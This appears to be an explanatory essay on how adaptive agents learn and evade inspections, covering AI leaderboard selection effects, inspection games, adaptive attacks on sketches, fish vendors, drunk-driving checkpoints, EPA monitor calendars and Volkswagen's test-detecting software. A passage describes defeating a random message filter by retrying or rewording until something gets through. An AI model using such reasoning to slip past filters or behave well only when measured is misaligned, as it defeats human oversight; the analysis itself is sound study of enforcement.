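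They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed questions, and checked 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it. For 391 of these, the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one version. One of the other three claims would lose its support if the developer had tested three or more versions. Many neighbouring ranks on a board like this therefore mean little, with or without hidden testing. The method also assumes that the developer's versions form a fixed family, so it gives no guarantee if the developer used the board's feedback to design new ones. The Ladder addresses that harder problem.

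### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each developer to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test multiple private versions as capacity permits, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June.

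Since September 2025, Arena has tagged privately tested models as "preliminary" until they collect enough new votes after release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These models' initial scores may be partly due to luck. The new votes, like Kaggle's second set of test cases, had no influence on which version the developer chose. But if the old votes still count towards the rating, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones only halves the part of the score that came from luck.

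If a developer has tuned a model to the tastes of Arena's users, new votes can't correct for that, because the same kinds of people cast them. Arena still gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models.

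## When do random checks beat fixed ones?

The reusable holdout adds random noise to its answers so that each one reveals less. Enforcers can also decide at random whether to check. Suppose a factory gains 90 on any day it dumps waste illegally, and is fined 400 if an inspector visits that day. The regulator can afford to visit one day in four.

If the inspector comes every fourth day, the factory will soon notice. It can then dump on the other three days, gain 270 every four days and never pay a fine. If the inspector instead decides each morning by chance, visiting with probability 1/4, the expected fine is 400 × 1/4 = 100 every day. Dumping then loses the factory 10 a day on average, even if it knows the probability and has kept a record of every past visit. In general, a violation that gains *g* doesn't pay if the fine *F* and the probability of a visit *p* satisfy

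*p* × *F* > *g*.

Here *p* has to be above 90/400, or 22.5%.

If the inspector overlooks one violation in five, the expected fine falls to 80 and dumping pays again. Dumping also pays if a fine of 300 would bankrupt the factory, or if the manager can see the inspector's car coming and shut the valve in time. The formula assumes that the manager cares only about the average result. A manager who dislikes risk will comply at a lower inspection rate, and one who enjoys risk may need a higher rate.

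### Why each day needs its own draw

An inspector who wants an even workload might visit a factory on one random day in every block of four. But after the visit, a factory that knows this system can dump without being caught for the rest of the block.

| How the inspector schedules visits | Days the factory knows are safe, per four days | Average gain from dumping on those days |
|---|---|---|
| Every fourth day | 3 | 270 |
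| One random day in each block of four | 1.5 on average | 135 |
| A separate draw each day, with probability 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Separate draws make the workload uneven. The inspector makes about 91 visits a year on average, but 75 or 108 would not be surprising, and the chance of no visits in a given ten-day period is about 6%. The regulator therefore needs some slack in its budget.

In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) works out how an inspector should use a fixed number of visits when the agent can count them. Suppose the inspector has one visit for four days, and the agent loses as much by getting caught as it gains from a successful violation. The inspector should then visit on the first day with probability 1/5. If the visit is still unused, the probability should rise to 1/4 on the second day, 1/3 on the third and 1 on the fourth. The visit then has a 40% chance of falling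 on the last day, compared with 25% if every day were equally likely. Saving the visit keeps the agent uncertain for longer, but the agent can still violate freely once the visit has been used.

The inspector in this model doesn't know about violations on days without a visit, but can choose the best inspection probabilities without that information. Von Stengel proves that these probabilities depend only on how many days and visits remain and how heavy the penalty is. The proof assumes that a visit always detects a violation and that the game ends when it does.

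### Committing to a gamble

The factory and the regulator are playing an *inspection game*. Suppose a visit costs the regulator 30, and dumping does 150 of damage unless a visit prevents it. If the regulator always visits, the factory complies and the visits waste money. If the regulator therefore stops visiting, the factory starts dumping and the regulator wants to resume visits. As *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side would always want to switch. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy, both randomise.

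In that equilibrium the regulator visits on 22.5% of days, which makes dumping and complying equally profitable for the factory. The factory dumps on 20% of days, because at that rate a visit prevents an average of 0.2 × 150 = 30 in damage, which is what the visit costs. The regulator loses an average of 30 a day whether or not it visits. A higher fine doesn't reduce dumping. If the fine doubles to 800, the regulator needs to visit on only 11.25% of days, but the factory still dumps on 20% of them, because that rate depends only on the cost of a visit and the damage it prevents.

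If the regulator can bind itself in advance to a 25% chance of a visit every day, and the factory believes it, the factory never dumps and the regulator's average cost falls from 30 to 7.50 a day. This is commitment to a *mixed strategy*, which assigns a probability to each possible action. A game in which one side commits first and the other responds is a *Stackelberg game*.

Keeping the commitment is the hard part. If the factory always complies, every visit seems to waste 30, and a regulator short of money will be tempted to skip some. The factory would be slow to notice. Twenty-five visits in 100 days fit an inspection rate of 25%, but they are also quite likely at 20%, where dumping is profitable. The regulator can make its commitment more credible by publishing the rate and letting outsiders check it, or it can visit more often than the formula requires. It benefits when the factory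 knows the true rate, because a manager who underestimates it may dump even though dumping is unprofitable.

### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police who protect several places have to decide how much of the time to guard each one, and an attacker can watch them for weeks before choosing a target. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, compare following a fixed schedule to committing to one move in rock, paper, scissors, which is certain to lose. If the player commits to choosing at random instead, the opponent can't predict the move.

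Guarding every target with equal probability is rarely best when some targets matter more than others. In one published example, an attacker gains 30 by attacking an unguarded target and loses 10 if the police are there. Suppose the attacker would gain 10 at a second target if it were unguarded and lose 10 if it were guarded, and the police can guard only one target at a time. If they guard each half the time, an attack on the first target gains 10 on average. If they guard the first target two-thirds of the time, an attack on either one gains only about 3.3 on average. Any other split would let the attacker gain more than that by attacking one of the targets.

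Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR since August 2007 to do this calculation for vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog patrols in the terminals. According to *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, the program allows for several types of attacker with different aims, such as smugglers and terrorists. It calculates the best probabilities and then draws each schedule at random. Jain and colleagues report that police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at ARMOR's checkpoints by January 2009.

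The police had rotated their checkpoints with some random changes, but they never used the same checkpoint two days in a row. Anyone who passed a checkpoint therefore knew that road would be clear the next day. Psychologists have found that people are generally bad at making up random sequences, and avoiding repeats is an easy mistake.

In simulations by Jain and colleagues, attackers observed the checkpoints for up to 100 days and looked for simple patterns. The police did better with ARMOR's schedules than with the old kinds. In another simulation, three dog teams on ARMOR's weighted schedule protected the terminals better than six teams assigned with equal probability. These results assume that attackers choose rationally, and they depend on the values the designers gave each target.

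Evidence from the airport is weaker. Police found 30 drug offences at checkpoints in 2008, compared with four in the 15 months before ARMOR, but the number of checkpoints varied, and Jain and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the figures. Nobody can count the attacks that ARMOR deterred. Officers can overrule the program by requiring or forbidding a particular checkpoint. Pita and colleagues note that frequent overrides could undo the benefits of the calculation, so ARMOR displays a warning when an officer requires an unlikely checkpoint or forbids a likely one.

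### When chance helps the agent

Random inspections deter the factory because getting caught brings a heavy penalty. Without a penalty, an agent can keep trying until a check misses. Suppose a message filter misses 10% of forbidden messages at random and the sender can retry without penalty. By the repetition formula, the chance of getting a message through within 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The sender doesn't have to learn anything or even change the message.

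A small penalty would be enough to deter this sender. Nine tries in ten fail, so if a successful message is worth 90, each try brings in 9 on average. Any penalty above 10 per failure would make trying unprofitable. But the enforcer has to be able to collect the penalty, which is difficult if the sender can open a new account after every failure.

An agent gains nothing by resending the same message to a deterministic filter, but the filter's answers are reliable, so an agent that varies its messages can learn from every answer. Random errors would slow that agent down, as they slow a binary search, but they would also let some forbidden messages through. The better choice therefore depends on whether the enforcer is more worried about agents that repeat their messages or agents that vary them.

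An enforcer can keep verdicts unpredictable and still prevent identical retries from getting a new verdict by computing the random part of each check from the message and a secret key. The same message then always gets the same verdict, just as Kario's fake decryptions are always the same for a given input. But each new wording gets a new draw, so if the agent can reword a message freely and the draws are independent, 20 versions again have an 88% chance of including one that gets through.

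### Fresh randomness and old randomness

A patrol that picks a new location at random every morning uses fresh randomness. An enforcer can also make a random choice once and keep using it, as a standard Bloom filter does with its hash functions, but an adaptive agent can gradually learn that choice.

Adding fresh noise to each trial doesn't necessarily keep a check's underlying limit secret. Suppose the check shifts its limit up or down by a new random amount every time. An agent can repeat the same action many times and see how often it gets through. The shifts average out, as do the random delays that some servers add to their replies, and doubling the noise makes the agent do only about four times as much work.

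The factory can average its observations in the same way, but it will learn only that the inspector comes on about a quarter of days. The regulator could have published that number, since it doesn't reveal whether the inspector is coming today. So noise protects an enforcer indefinitely only if the average reveals nothing the enforcer needs to hide.

Hardt and Woodruff (2012) proved in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* that noise fails in this way for a large class of programs. A *linear sketch* is a short summary of a long list of numbers. For example, a program might draw random weights once, use them to calculate 100 weighted totals of 10,000 numbers, and estimate from these totals how large the numbers are overall. The estimate is very likely to be good for any list chosen without knowledge of the weights.

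But 100 totals can't capture everything about 10,000 numbers, so there are lists of very large numbers for which every total is zero. The program can't tell these lists from a list of zeros. Anyone is unlikely to find one by accident but might find one on purpose. Hardt and Woodruff give the example of a stock trader who uses sketches to follow the orders on an exchange. A competitor who sees how she reacts could place orders designed to mislead her program.

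In the proof, the agent submits random lists and notes which ones the program reports as large. These lists tend to match the hidden weights slightly better than the others. One such list reveals almost nothing, but the agent can combine many of them to work out one pattern that the program measures. It then looks for the next pattern, and once it has found nearly all of them, what remains is the blind spot. The method takes a polynomial number of queries and works against every linear sketch that isn't almost as long as the list itself.

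It also holds if the program adds fresh randomness to every answer, and even if it has unlimited computing power. A secret key, which repairs a Bloom filter, doesn't help here, probably because a Bloom filter can scramble each entry before processing it, while a linear sketch has to add up its numbers as they are.

Drawing new weights for every query would stop the agent, but this isn't always possible. A program that kept only the totals can't recalculate them with new weights, because it no longer has the original list. Hardt and Woodruff also mention a ship's radar that has to track one missile after another and can't change its weights in between.

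More recent work shows how much longer noise can keep a sketch reliable. If an agent plans all its queries in advance, the number that a sketch with *k* totals can answer grows exponentially with *k*. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) shows that against an adaptive agent, the usual version of one popular sketch fails after a number of queries roughly proportional to its size. A modified version lasts for a number proportional to the square of its size. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes a general defence with a similar effect, where a program keeps about √*t* independent copies of a sketch to answer *t* adaptive queries. A million queries would take about 1,000 copies.

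Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, proved that for estimates of overall size, no defence can withstand much more than *k*² queries while the sketch stays fixed. Their agent succeeds even against a program that is designed with knowledge of the attack, stores every earlier query and changes its random rule after each answer. With 1,000 totals, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, noise can raise the number of queries the agent needs from about a thousand to about a million. Making the answers ten times as accurate can reduce that number by a factor of up to 100. An enforcer can use these numbers to decide how many queries to allow before drawing new weights.

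### When it is better to announce the check

Random inspection works only if the enforcer can inspect often enough. Suppose the regulator's budget shrinks until it can visit each factory only once every ten days on average. The expected fine is then 40 a day, and every factory dumps waste every day. The regulator could instead tell 40% of the factories that it will visit each of them with a probability of 25% a day, and not inspect the rest. This takes the same number of visits, and the factories it inspects comply.

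Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, applies this reasoning to exams. Critics often say that teachers who announce what will be on a test encourage students to ignore everything else. Lazear argues that the best policy depends on how hard it is to learn and to monitor learning, and that incentives have to be concentrated on a few things when learning is hard.

Suppose a course has 100 topics and the exam tests ten of them, with ten points for each. If the teacher keeps the ten topics secret, learning each of the 100 is worth one point on average. An able student, who needs half a point's worth of effort to learn a topic, learns all 100. A struggling student, who needs four points' worth, learns none. If the teacher announces the ten topics, each is worth ten points and both students learn only those ten, so the struggling student learns more than before and the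 able one learns less.

The teacher can do better by announcing less. If the exam draws its ten topics from a published list of 20, each listed topic is worth five points on average, and the struggling student learns all 20. In a class with both struggling and able students, the teacher could draw five topics from a list of 12 and the other five from the remaining 88. A listed topic is then worth about 4.2 points on average and an unlisted one about 0.6, so the struggling student learns the list and the able student learns the whole course.

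Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, extend the argument to policing. They imagine a town of 100 people, half of whom would never commit a crime. The other half will commit one unless they are certain of getting caught, and the police can check only 50 people. If the police choose those 50 at random, nobody is certain of getting caught and there are 50 crimes. If they announce that they will check all 50 people with brown eyes and nobody else, only the would-be criminals with blue eyes go ahead, and there are about 25 crimes. Eye colour has nothing to do with crime in this example, so the police gain only by treating otherwise identical people differently and telling them so.

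Whether such a crackdown helps depends on how violations fall as inspections increase. Suppose 50% of drivers speed when there are no inspections, 30% speed at an inspection rate of 10%, and 20% speed at a rate of 20%. The first inspections reduce speeding the most, so inspecting everyone at 10% leaves 30% speeding, while a crackdown that inspects half of the drivers at 20% and the others not at all leaves 35%. But if a rate of 10% lowers speeding only to 48%, and a rate of 20% still lowers it to 20%, then inspecting everyone at 10% leaves 48% speeding and the crackdown still leaves 35%.

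Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police normally need no more than two groups. They also show that leaving the second group completely alone, as Lazear's scheme does, is often a mistake. The proof assumes that the police know how the gains from crime are distributed across the population, and that people know how closely the police are watching them.

Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders used a similar approach on highways. They announced on the radio, in newspapers and online which stretch of road they would monitor with radar and during which six-hour period, but not the direction, exact place or exact time. On the two main highways, a driver's chance of passing the radar was 20% to 24% during announced periods and 1% to 2% otherwise. When the police received funds to process more than twice as many tickets, they kept the chance of passing the radar in each announced period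 about the same and raised the number of periods from 66 in 2000 to 337 in 2002, as the theory predicts.

The announcements reduced the number of speeding drivers on those two highways by 5% to 19%, depending on the road and the statistical model. Only about 3% to 5% of drivers were speeding to begin with, so the absolute change was small. Eeckhout and colleagues could not observe the full distribution of drivers' gains from speeding, so they tested the theory's predictions but not the condition it depends on.

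Some criminologists instead see crackdowns as a bluff, in which a brief show of force makes people overestimate the risk of being caught for some time afterwards. They advise police to end a crackdown quietly, and one of them warns that the bluff will lose its effect if used often. An agent that keeps testing the police would discover the true risk. In the theory of Eeckhout and colleagues, crackdowns work even though people know the true risk from the start.

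People can defeat this kind of crackdown by moving out of the group under scrutiny. That was hard in Belgium, where the alternative to a highway was a slower country road with traffic lights, and few drivers could easily shift their trip by several hours. The regulator's factories could do it more easily. If the regulator announced more inspections for certain days, a factory could store its waste until they were over. If it concentrated on certain factories, their owners could truck the waste to the others.

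## What happened when people and firms learned an inspection pattern?

In September 2015, many street vendors in Chile evaded a crackdown on illegal fish by selling it on days and in markets that inspectors didn't visit. Where inspectors did come, vendors learned to hide the fish. This evidence comes from a randomised trial, as does similar evidence about drunk drivers in India. The evidence on air pollution in the United States and on Volkswagen's diesel cars is observational, and in those two cases nobody had to discover the inspection pattern because it was public from the start.

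### Hake sellers in Chile

Hake is the fish that low- and middle-income Chileans eat most, and overfishing threatens it. The government bans catching and selling it every September, when it reproduces. Sernapesca, the national fisheries agency, can't easily watch the fishermen, who go out at night from hundreds of coastal villages, so it inspected the street markets where most customers buy their hake. Vendors travel between these markets in groups called circuits, visiting each neighbourhood on fixed days of the week. Inspectors who found hake on a stall confiscated it and fined the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings.

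*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes a trial with 106 circuits in the five regions that land 98% of Chile's hake, excluding the city of Santiago. The researchers assigned 83 circuits to inspections and 23 to none. In 39 of the 83, inspectors followed the same schedule every week. In the other 44, the researchers varied the day at random without changing the number of visits. They also randomly assigned 49 of the 83 circuits to one visit a week and the other 34 to two. The inspectors didn't know about the study.

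The researchers measured illegal sales by training 29 *mystery shoppers*, mostly women between 40 and 50, who looked like typical customers. Fines would have been a poor measure, because a vendor who hides the fish well pays none. The shoppers made about 900 visits to fish stalls that month and asked for hake even when they saw none. Nobody told them which markets had inspections.

The table shows how much each policy reduced the chance that a stall would sell a mystery shopper any hake, whether displayed, hidden or supposedly frozen. These reductions are in addition to a fall of 36 percentage points in the control markets over the same weeks.

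| Policy | Extra reduction (percentage points) | Approximate 95% margin of error | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable visits | 6 | ±16 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable visits | 19 | ±18 | $4.51 |
| Two visits a week | 7 | ±19 | $17.79 |
| One visit a week | 16 | ±18 | $4.13 |
| Information campaign, no visits | 13 | ±15 | $4.98 |

Unpredictable visits did better than predictable ones. If the schedule made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Unpredictable visits cost Sernapesca about 10% more, because staff had to be on call for longer, but saved roughly three times as many fish. The gap between one visit a week and two is much less certain, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 28% of the time.

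### How the vendors adapted

Under a predictable schedule, inspectors tended to return to the same market on the same weekday. Vendors sold less hake there on those days, and some closed their stalls, but vendors kept selling hake at the circuit's other markets. This part of the evidence is observational, because Sernapesca chose which of a circuit's markets to visit, partly for practical reasons.

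Vendors also learned how the inspectors searched. Some kept hake in a cooler behind their price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others laid it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors for it. The claim about freezing was usually false. Many vendors assured the mystery shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell it.

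Both tricks made the fish harder to sell, since customers prefer fresh fish and can't see what is in a cooler, but they still made the inspections less effective. In markets with inspections but no information campaign, sales of openly displayed hake fell by 18 points more than in the control markets. Sales of hake in any form fell by only 13 points more, and that difference could be due to chance.

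By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding it or passing it off as frozen. After a fourth visit, almost all of them were. Some of this increase may have come from open sellers who stopped selling hake, which would raise the share of hiders among the rest even if nobody learned anything. But the mystery shoppers found no hidden or "frozen" hake in control markets more than ten kilometres from any inspections, so the inspections must have caused some of the hiding.

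### Can more inspections make things worse?

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the result for frequency with a model in which every visit has two effects. It makes the vendor expect more visits, which discourages selling, and it teaches the vendor how to avoid a fine, which encourages selling. A vendor who hides the hake expects to earn

*v* − *F* × *p* × (1 − *s*) − *c*

a day. Here *v* is the profit from selling hake, *F* is the fine, *p* is the chance of a visit as the vendor sees it, *s* is the chance that hiding works, and *c* is what hiding costs in lost custom and trouble.

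Suppose a day's hake brings in $20, the fine is $200 and the vendor thinks the chance of a visit is 15%. The expected fine is $30, so selling openly loses $10 a day on average. Hiding the fish costs $5 a day, which adds to the loss if it doesn't work. After several visits, the vendor knows where inspectors look, and hiding works 70% of the time. The expected fine falls to $9, and the vendor makes $6 a day on average. If the extra visits raise the vendor's estimate of the risk to 20%, hiding still earns $3. Learning to hide this well raises the chance of a visit above which the vendor should stop selling from 10% to 25%.

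In the model, vendors can't learn to hide perfectly, so more visits deter them more once they have learned all they can. The model therefore doesn't imply that fewer inspections are better in general. In the researchers' 30-day simulation, frequent visits worked better at first, worse between about day 12 and day 24, and better again after that. The middle period matters so much because the ban lasts only a month.

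The two inspection frequencies had similar effects in the first week of the trial, but by the end, vendors inspected more often were selling more hake. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that a regulator may do better by holding back some inspections even when they are cheap. The evidence for this is weak because the difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers had not specified their tests of learning before the trial. The cost of $17.79 per fish for frequent visits depends on the same uncertain difference.

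Another limitation is that the main measure records only whether a stall would sell hake, not how much it sold, because a shopper who asked about quantities would have made vendors suspicious. A vendor who cut sales from 50 fish to five would count as unchanged.

### Telling the customers instead

In some areas Sernapesca also tried to reduce demand. It mailed about 20,000 letters, at least 13,000 of which arrived, handed out 80,000 flyers and put up 3,000 posters asking people to respect the ban. In markets that had the campaign but no inspections, hake sales fell by 13 points more than in the control markets. No vendors in these markets hid their hake or claimed that it was frozen, since neither would win back a customer who had decided not to buy hake.

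The campaign was less effective than unpredictable inspections but cost about the same per fish. In the 2019 version of their paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak estimated that it was two-thirds as effective as the best inspection scheme. Combining it with inspections brought no clear additional benefit. The Chilean government expanded the campaign in 2016 and used similar ones for three other species. It expected vendors to eventually find more ways around inspections, so Sernapesca would have to keep revising the inspections.

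### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

Police chiefs in the Indian state of Rajasthan listed the three best places in their areas to catch drunk drivers. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues then randomly decided how each police station would use its list (*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, 2024). Some stations always put their checkpoint at the best place and, as far as possible, on the best day of the week. Others moved it among the three places on random days, and a control group carried on as before. The trial began with 40 stations in 2010 and expanded to 183 in 2011. According to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, 123 of those 183 ran checkpoints.

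The checkpoints ran from 7 pm to 10 pm, one to three times a week, for one to three months. Officers smelled drivers' breath and gave a breathalyser test to anyone who seemed drunk. Drivers who failed the test temporarily lost their vehicles and usually paid a fine of about $50. This was new to most people. Surveyors saw the police run a checkpoint on only seven of the 925 nights they spent at control stations.

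During the crackdown and the three months after it, rotating checkpoints reduced accidents at night by 17% and deaths at night by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. In their paper's introduction, Banerjee and colleagues give the same percentages for all stations with checkpoints and attribute them mainly to the rotating ones, so the exact effect of rotating checkpoints is a little unclear. A control station had only about one death at night every 50 days, so a 25% reduction means about one fewer death per station every 200 days.

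The number of drunk drivers caught per night held steady at rotating checkpoints but fell over time at fixed ones. Many drunk drivers had probably switched to another road, since night-time accidents in the area did not fall as they should have if the fixed checkpoints were making drivers sober. A police chief who looked only at the arrests might have mistaken this for a drop in drunk driving.

Banerjee and colleagues model the drivers' learning as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds can learn about each one only by playing it. Similarly, a driver learns how risky a road is by using it. From the data, the researchers estimate that drivers had almost no idea at first how often police would check the most popular road, and so learned very quickly.

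A driver who starts avoiding a road, or stops drinking before driving, also stops gathering evidence about enforcement and may not notice when the police leave. This may help explain why accidents stayed lower for three months after the rotating checkpoints ended. An agent that learns only through its own violations can keep obeying a rule long after enforcement ends.

The rotating checkpoints were harder to predict, but they also covered three roads instead of one, so the trial doesn't show that unpredictability alone made the difference. A driver who met the police on two different roads may have concluded that they were everywhere. Testing unpredictability by itself would require comparing random rotation with fixed rotation among the same three places.

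The results also call for caution because the accident reports don't record whether anyone was drunk, and the researchers had to leave out two months in which the data didn't separate day from night. They registered the trial publicly only in August 2017, years after the fieldwork, so the registration can't show which outcomes they had planned to study.

The best policy for the police depends heavily on the model. In Banerjee's 2017 registry entry, it puts half of the checkpoints on less popular roads. In the 2024 paper, the best policy for drivers at the time is a 100-day campaign, long enough to convince them that police are checking every road. If drivers had understood the police strategy from the start, 20 days with 90% of checkpoints on the most popular road would have been enough, because drivers who already know that crackdowns happen need only a sign that one has begun.

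### Air monitors with a published calendar

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, the tiny particles in smoke, dust and exhaust fumes. If the air in a county exceeds the limits, its factories face stricter permits and the state can lose federal money for roads. Monitoring is expensive, so the EPA has long allowed many sites to measure the air only one day in six. In 1993 that cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily measurements. The EPA published each year's monitoring dates on its website in advance.

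Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites where the ground monitor ran one day in six. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Levels were similar across the five unmonitored days and dipped sharply on the sixth, when the monitor ran.

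The study is observational, since nobody randomised the calendar, but few other explanations fit. Any other cause of the dip would have to follow the same six-day cycle, which neither the working week nor the weather does. Zou also found no dip where nobody had a reason to produce one, either around sites that measured every day or around monitors that ran on the same calendar but measured other pollutants with no legal limit to enforce. When one of the six-day sites closed, the dip there disappeared.

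The gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days varied widely. It was more than 7% when a county's pollution had exceeded the annual limit in the previous month, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean. Pollution seems to have fallen on monitored days without rising on the others. After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on what would have been its monitoring days and hardly changed on the rest. Somebody was apparently cutting pollution on monitored days when the county was at risk of failing, rather than routinely moving dirty work to unmonitored days.

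The satellite can't show who was responsible, but local governments probably had a part in it. They issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy, and they have some discretion over when. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitoring day, which accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which usually run at about 60% of capacity and can easily shift production by a day. Doing the same would be very costly for a coal power station, which often runs around the clock.

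### A follow-up with different results

Sites that measured every third day showed no clear gap in Zou's data, which suggested that doubling the frequency from every sixth day might solve most of the problem. *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, casts doubt on this. It found that from 2014 to 2020, pollution at the every-third-day sites was about 9% higher on unmonitored days, while the results for the every-sixth-day sites were inconclusive. If the gaps it found at individual sites are real, 31 sites that appeared to meet the current limit exceeded it.

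The two studies used different data as well as different years. Zou chose satellite measurements with as little processing as possible. The Inspector General used estimates from a model that combines satellite data, weather and readings from monitors on the ground. Such a model has more data for a place on days when the monitor there is running, which could create a difference between its estimates for monitored and unmonitored days. The Inspector General's statistical method was also simpler. It compared pollution only with the monitor's status and didn't exclude wildfires.

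The Inspector General also found that pollution was about 4% higher on days when sites missed a reading. The calendar can't explain this difference, because these sites were supposed to measure every day. A local agency that expects bad air could schedule maintenance for that day. The Inspector General found no proof that any agency had done so, but Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a way to check by comparing missing readings with the agencies' own pollution warnings.

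The EPA disputes the Inspector General's findings and reported that its own analyses didn't support them, but it didn't share those analyses with the Inspector General's office. It nevertheless stopped posting the calendar in December 2024 and now sends it only to those who need it. This may do little to hide the schedule, because local agencies still get the dates, and Zou's results suggest that some of them have been using the calendar to their advantage. Anyone with an old calendar can also work out future dates as long as the EPA keeps to a strict cycle.

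Continuous monitors avoid the problem because they run every day. They also cost less to run, about $22,000 a year compared with $41,000 for monitors that need a technician to collect each sample. Between 2014 and 2023, the share of sites with an intermittent schedule fell from 58% to 20%.

### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

Volkswagen's engineers could find out in advance how emissions would be tested. Regulators had published the laboratory procedure, in which a car on rollers follows a set pattern of speeds, so that results would be comparable. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the test from clues such as the car's speed, the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running. It turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

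Researchers from West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The EPA publicly accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen then acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Zou notes that this resembles the air monitors, where pollution was also unusually low only while someone was measuring it.

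Since September 2017, new car models in the European Union have had to pass an emissions test on real roads as well as in the laboratory. Traffic, hills and drivers vary, so software can't recognise the road test by a fixed pattern of speeds. But the rules specify which temperatures, altitudes and driving styles are allowed in a valid trip, so a manufacturer could design a car that is clean only within those limits.

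### Learning by trial and learning by reading

| Who adapted | What they knew | How they knew it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish vendors in Chile | The inspectors' days and markets, and how they searched | Repeated visits | Randomised trial, with observational evidence on moves between markets |
| Drivers in Rajasthan | Which road had the checkpoint | Mostly by driving past it | Randomised trial |
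| US local governments and probably factories | The monitoring dates | A published calendar | Observational |
| Volkswagen | The conditions of the laboratory test | A published procedure | Direct measurements and the company's admission |

The vendors and drivers risked penalties while they learned. A vendor needed several inspections to discover which hiding places worked, and each inspection could bring a fine of two weeks' earnings. Sernapesca could have made some of that knowledge useless by telling its inspectors to look in the coolers. A factory manager with the EPA's calendar knew a year's dates at once and risked nothing by reading it. The manager would have learned nothing new from more frequent monitoring, so the drawback of frequent inspections in the Chilean model doesn't apply in that case.

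An agent can also combine the two methods. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a company in Texas that in 2017 received readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes. The state treats such data as public and supplies them to anyone with a suitable server. According to press reports, the company used the readings to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would detect less pollution. If so, it had nearly 300 readings a day from which to learn how much it could emit unnoticed. The company had arranged similar access for a plant in Oklahoma, but officials there ended that access after receiving an allegation that a company was changing its operations to keep its readings below the limit.

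## Does it help to limit the number of tries and watch for patterns?

Officials in Oklahoma stopped sending a company live readings from an air monitor, which left the company with nothing to learn from. A website, by contrast, has to tell users whether a password worked, because honest customers need to log in and sometimes mistype their passwords. But it can limit the number of wrong guesses.

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, limits failed logins on one account to 100 in a row with the same password or code device. The site must then disable that login method until the owner sets it up again. NIST chose 100 by weighing the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering a locked account.

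A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses cover 0.01% of them. The risk is almost the same if the code changes every 30 seconds, as it does in many phone apps, because ruling out 100 failed codes would hardly improve later guesses. A limit of five guesses would reduce the risk to 0.0005%, but it would lock out many more people who had forgotten a password.

NIST sets lower limits for a PIN that unlocks a device and for fingerprints and faces.

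| Check | Failures allowed in a row | Chance that a guesser gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit one-time code | 100 | 0.01% |
| Four-digit PIN on a device | 10 | 0.1% |
| Six-digit PIN on a device | 10 | 0.001% |
| Fingerprint or face | 50 | about 0.5% |

The PIN figures assume that owners choose at random. Many don't, so NIST suggests rejecting common choices such as 123456. The last figure assumes that a stranger's fingerprint or face matches once in 10,000 attempts, the highest rate NIST permits, and that attempts are independent. The real chance is probably lower, because a stranger who presents the same finger 50 times will mostly get the same result. NIST allows 100 failures if the system can detect photos and fake fingers. In the last three rows, the agent also needs the owner's device.

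### Guesses that the limit misses

The NIST limit counts only failures in a row. NIST recommends resetting the count whenever the owner logs in, so that old mistakes don't add up to a lockout. If the owner logs in every day, an attacker could make 99 guesses a day, or about 36,000 a year. Over that year, the attacker would have about a 3.5% chance of guessing a changing six-digit code. Sites often ask for such a code only after the correct password, which keeps most attackers from reaching that step.

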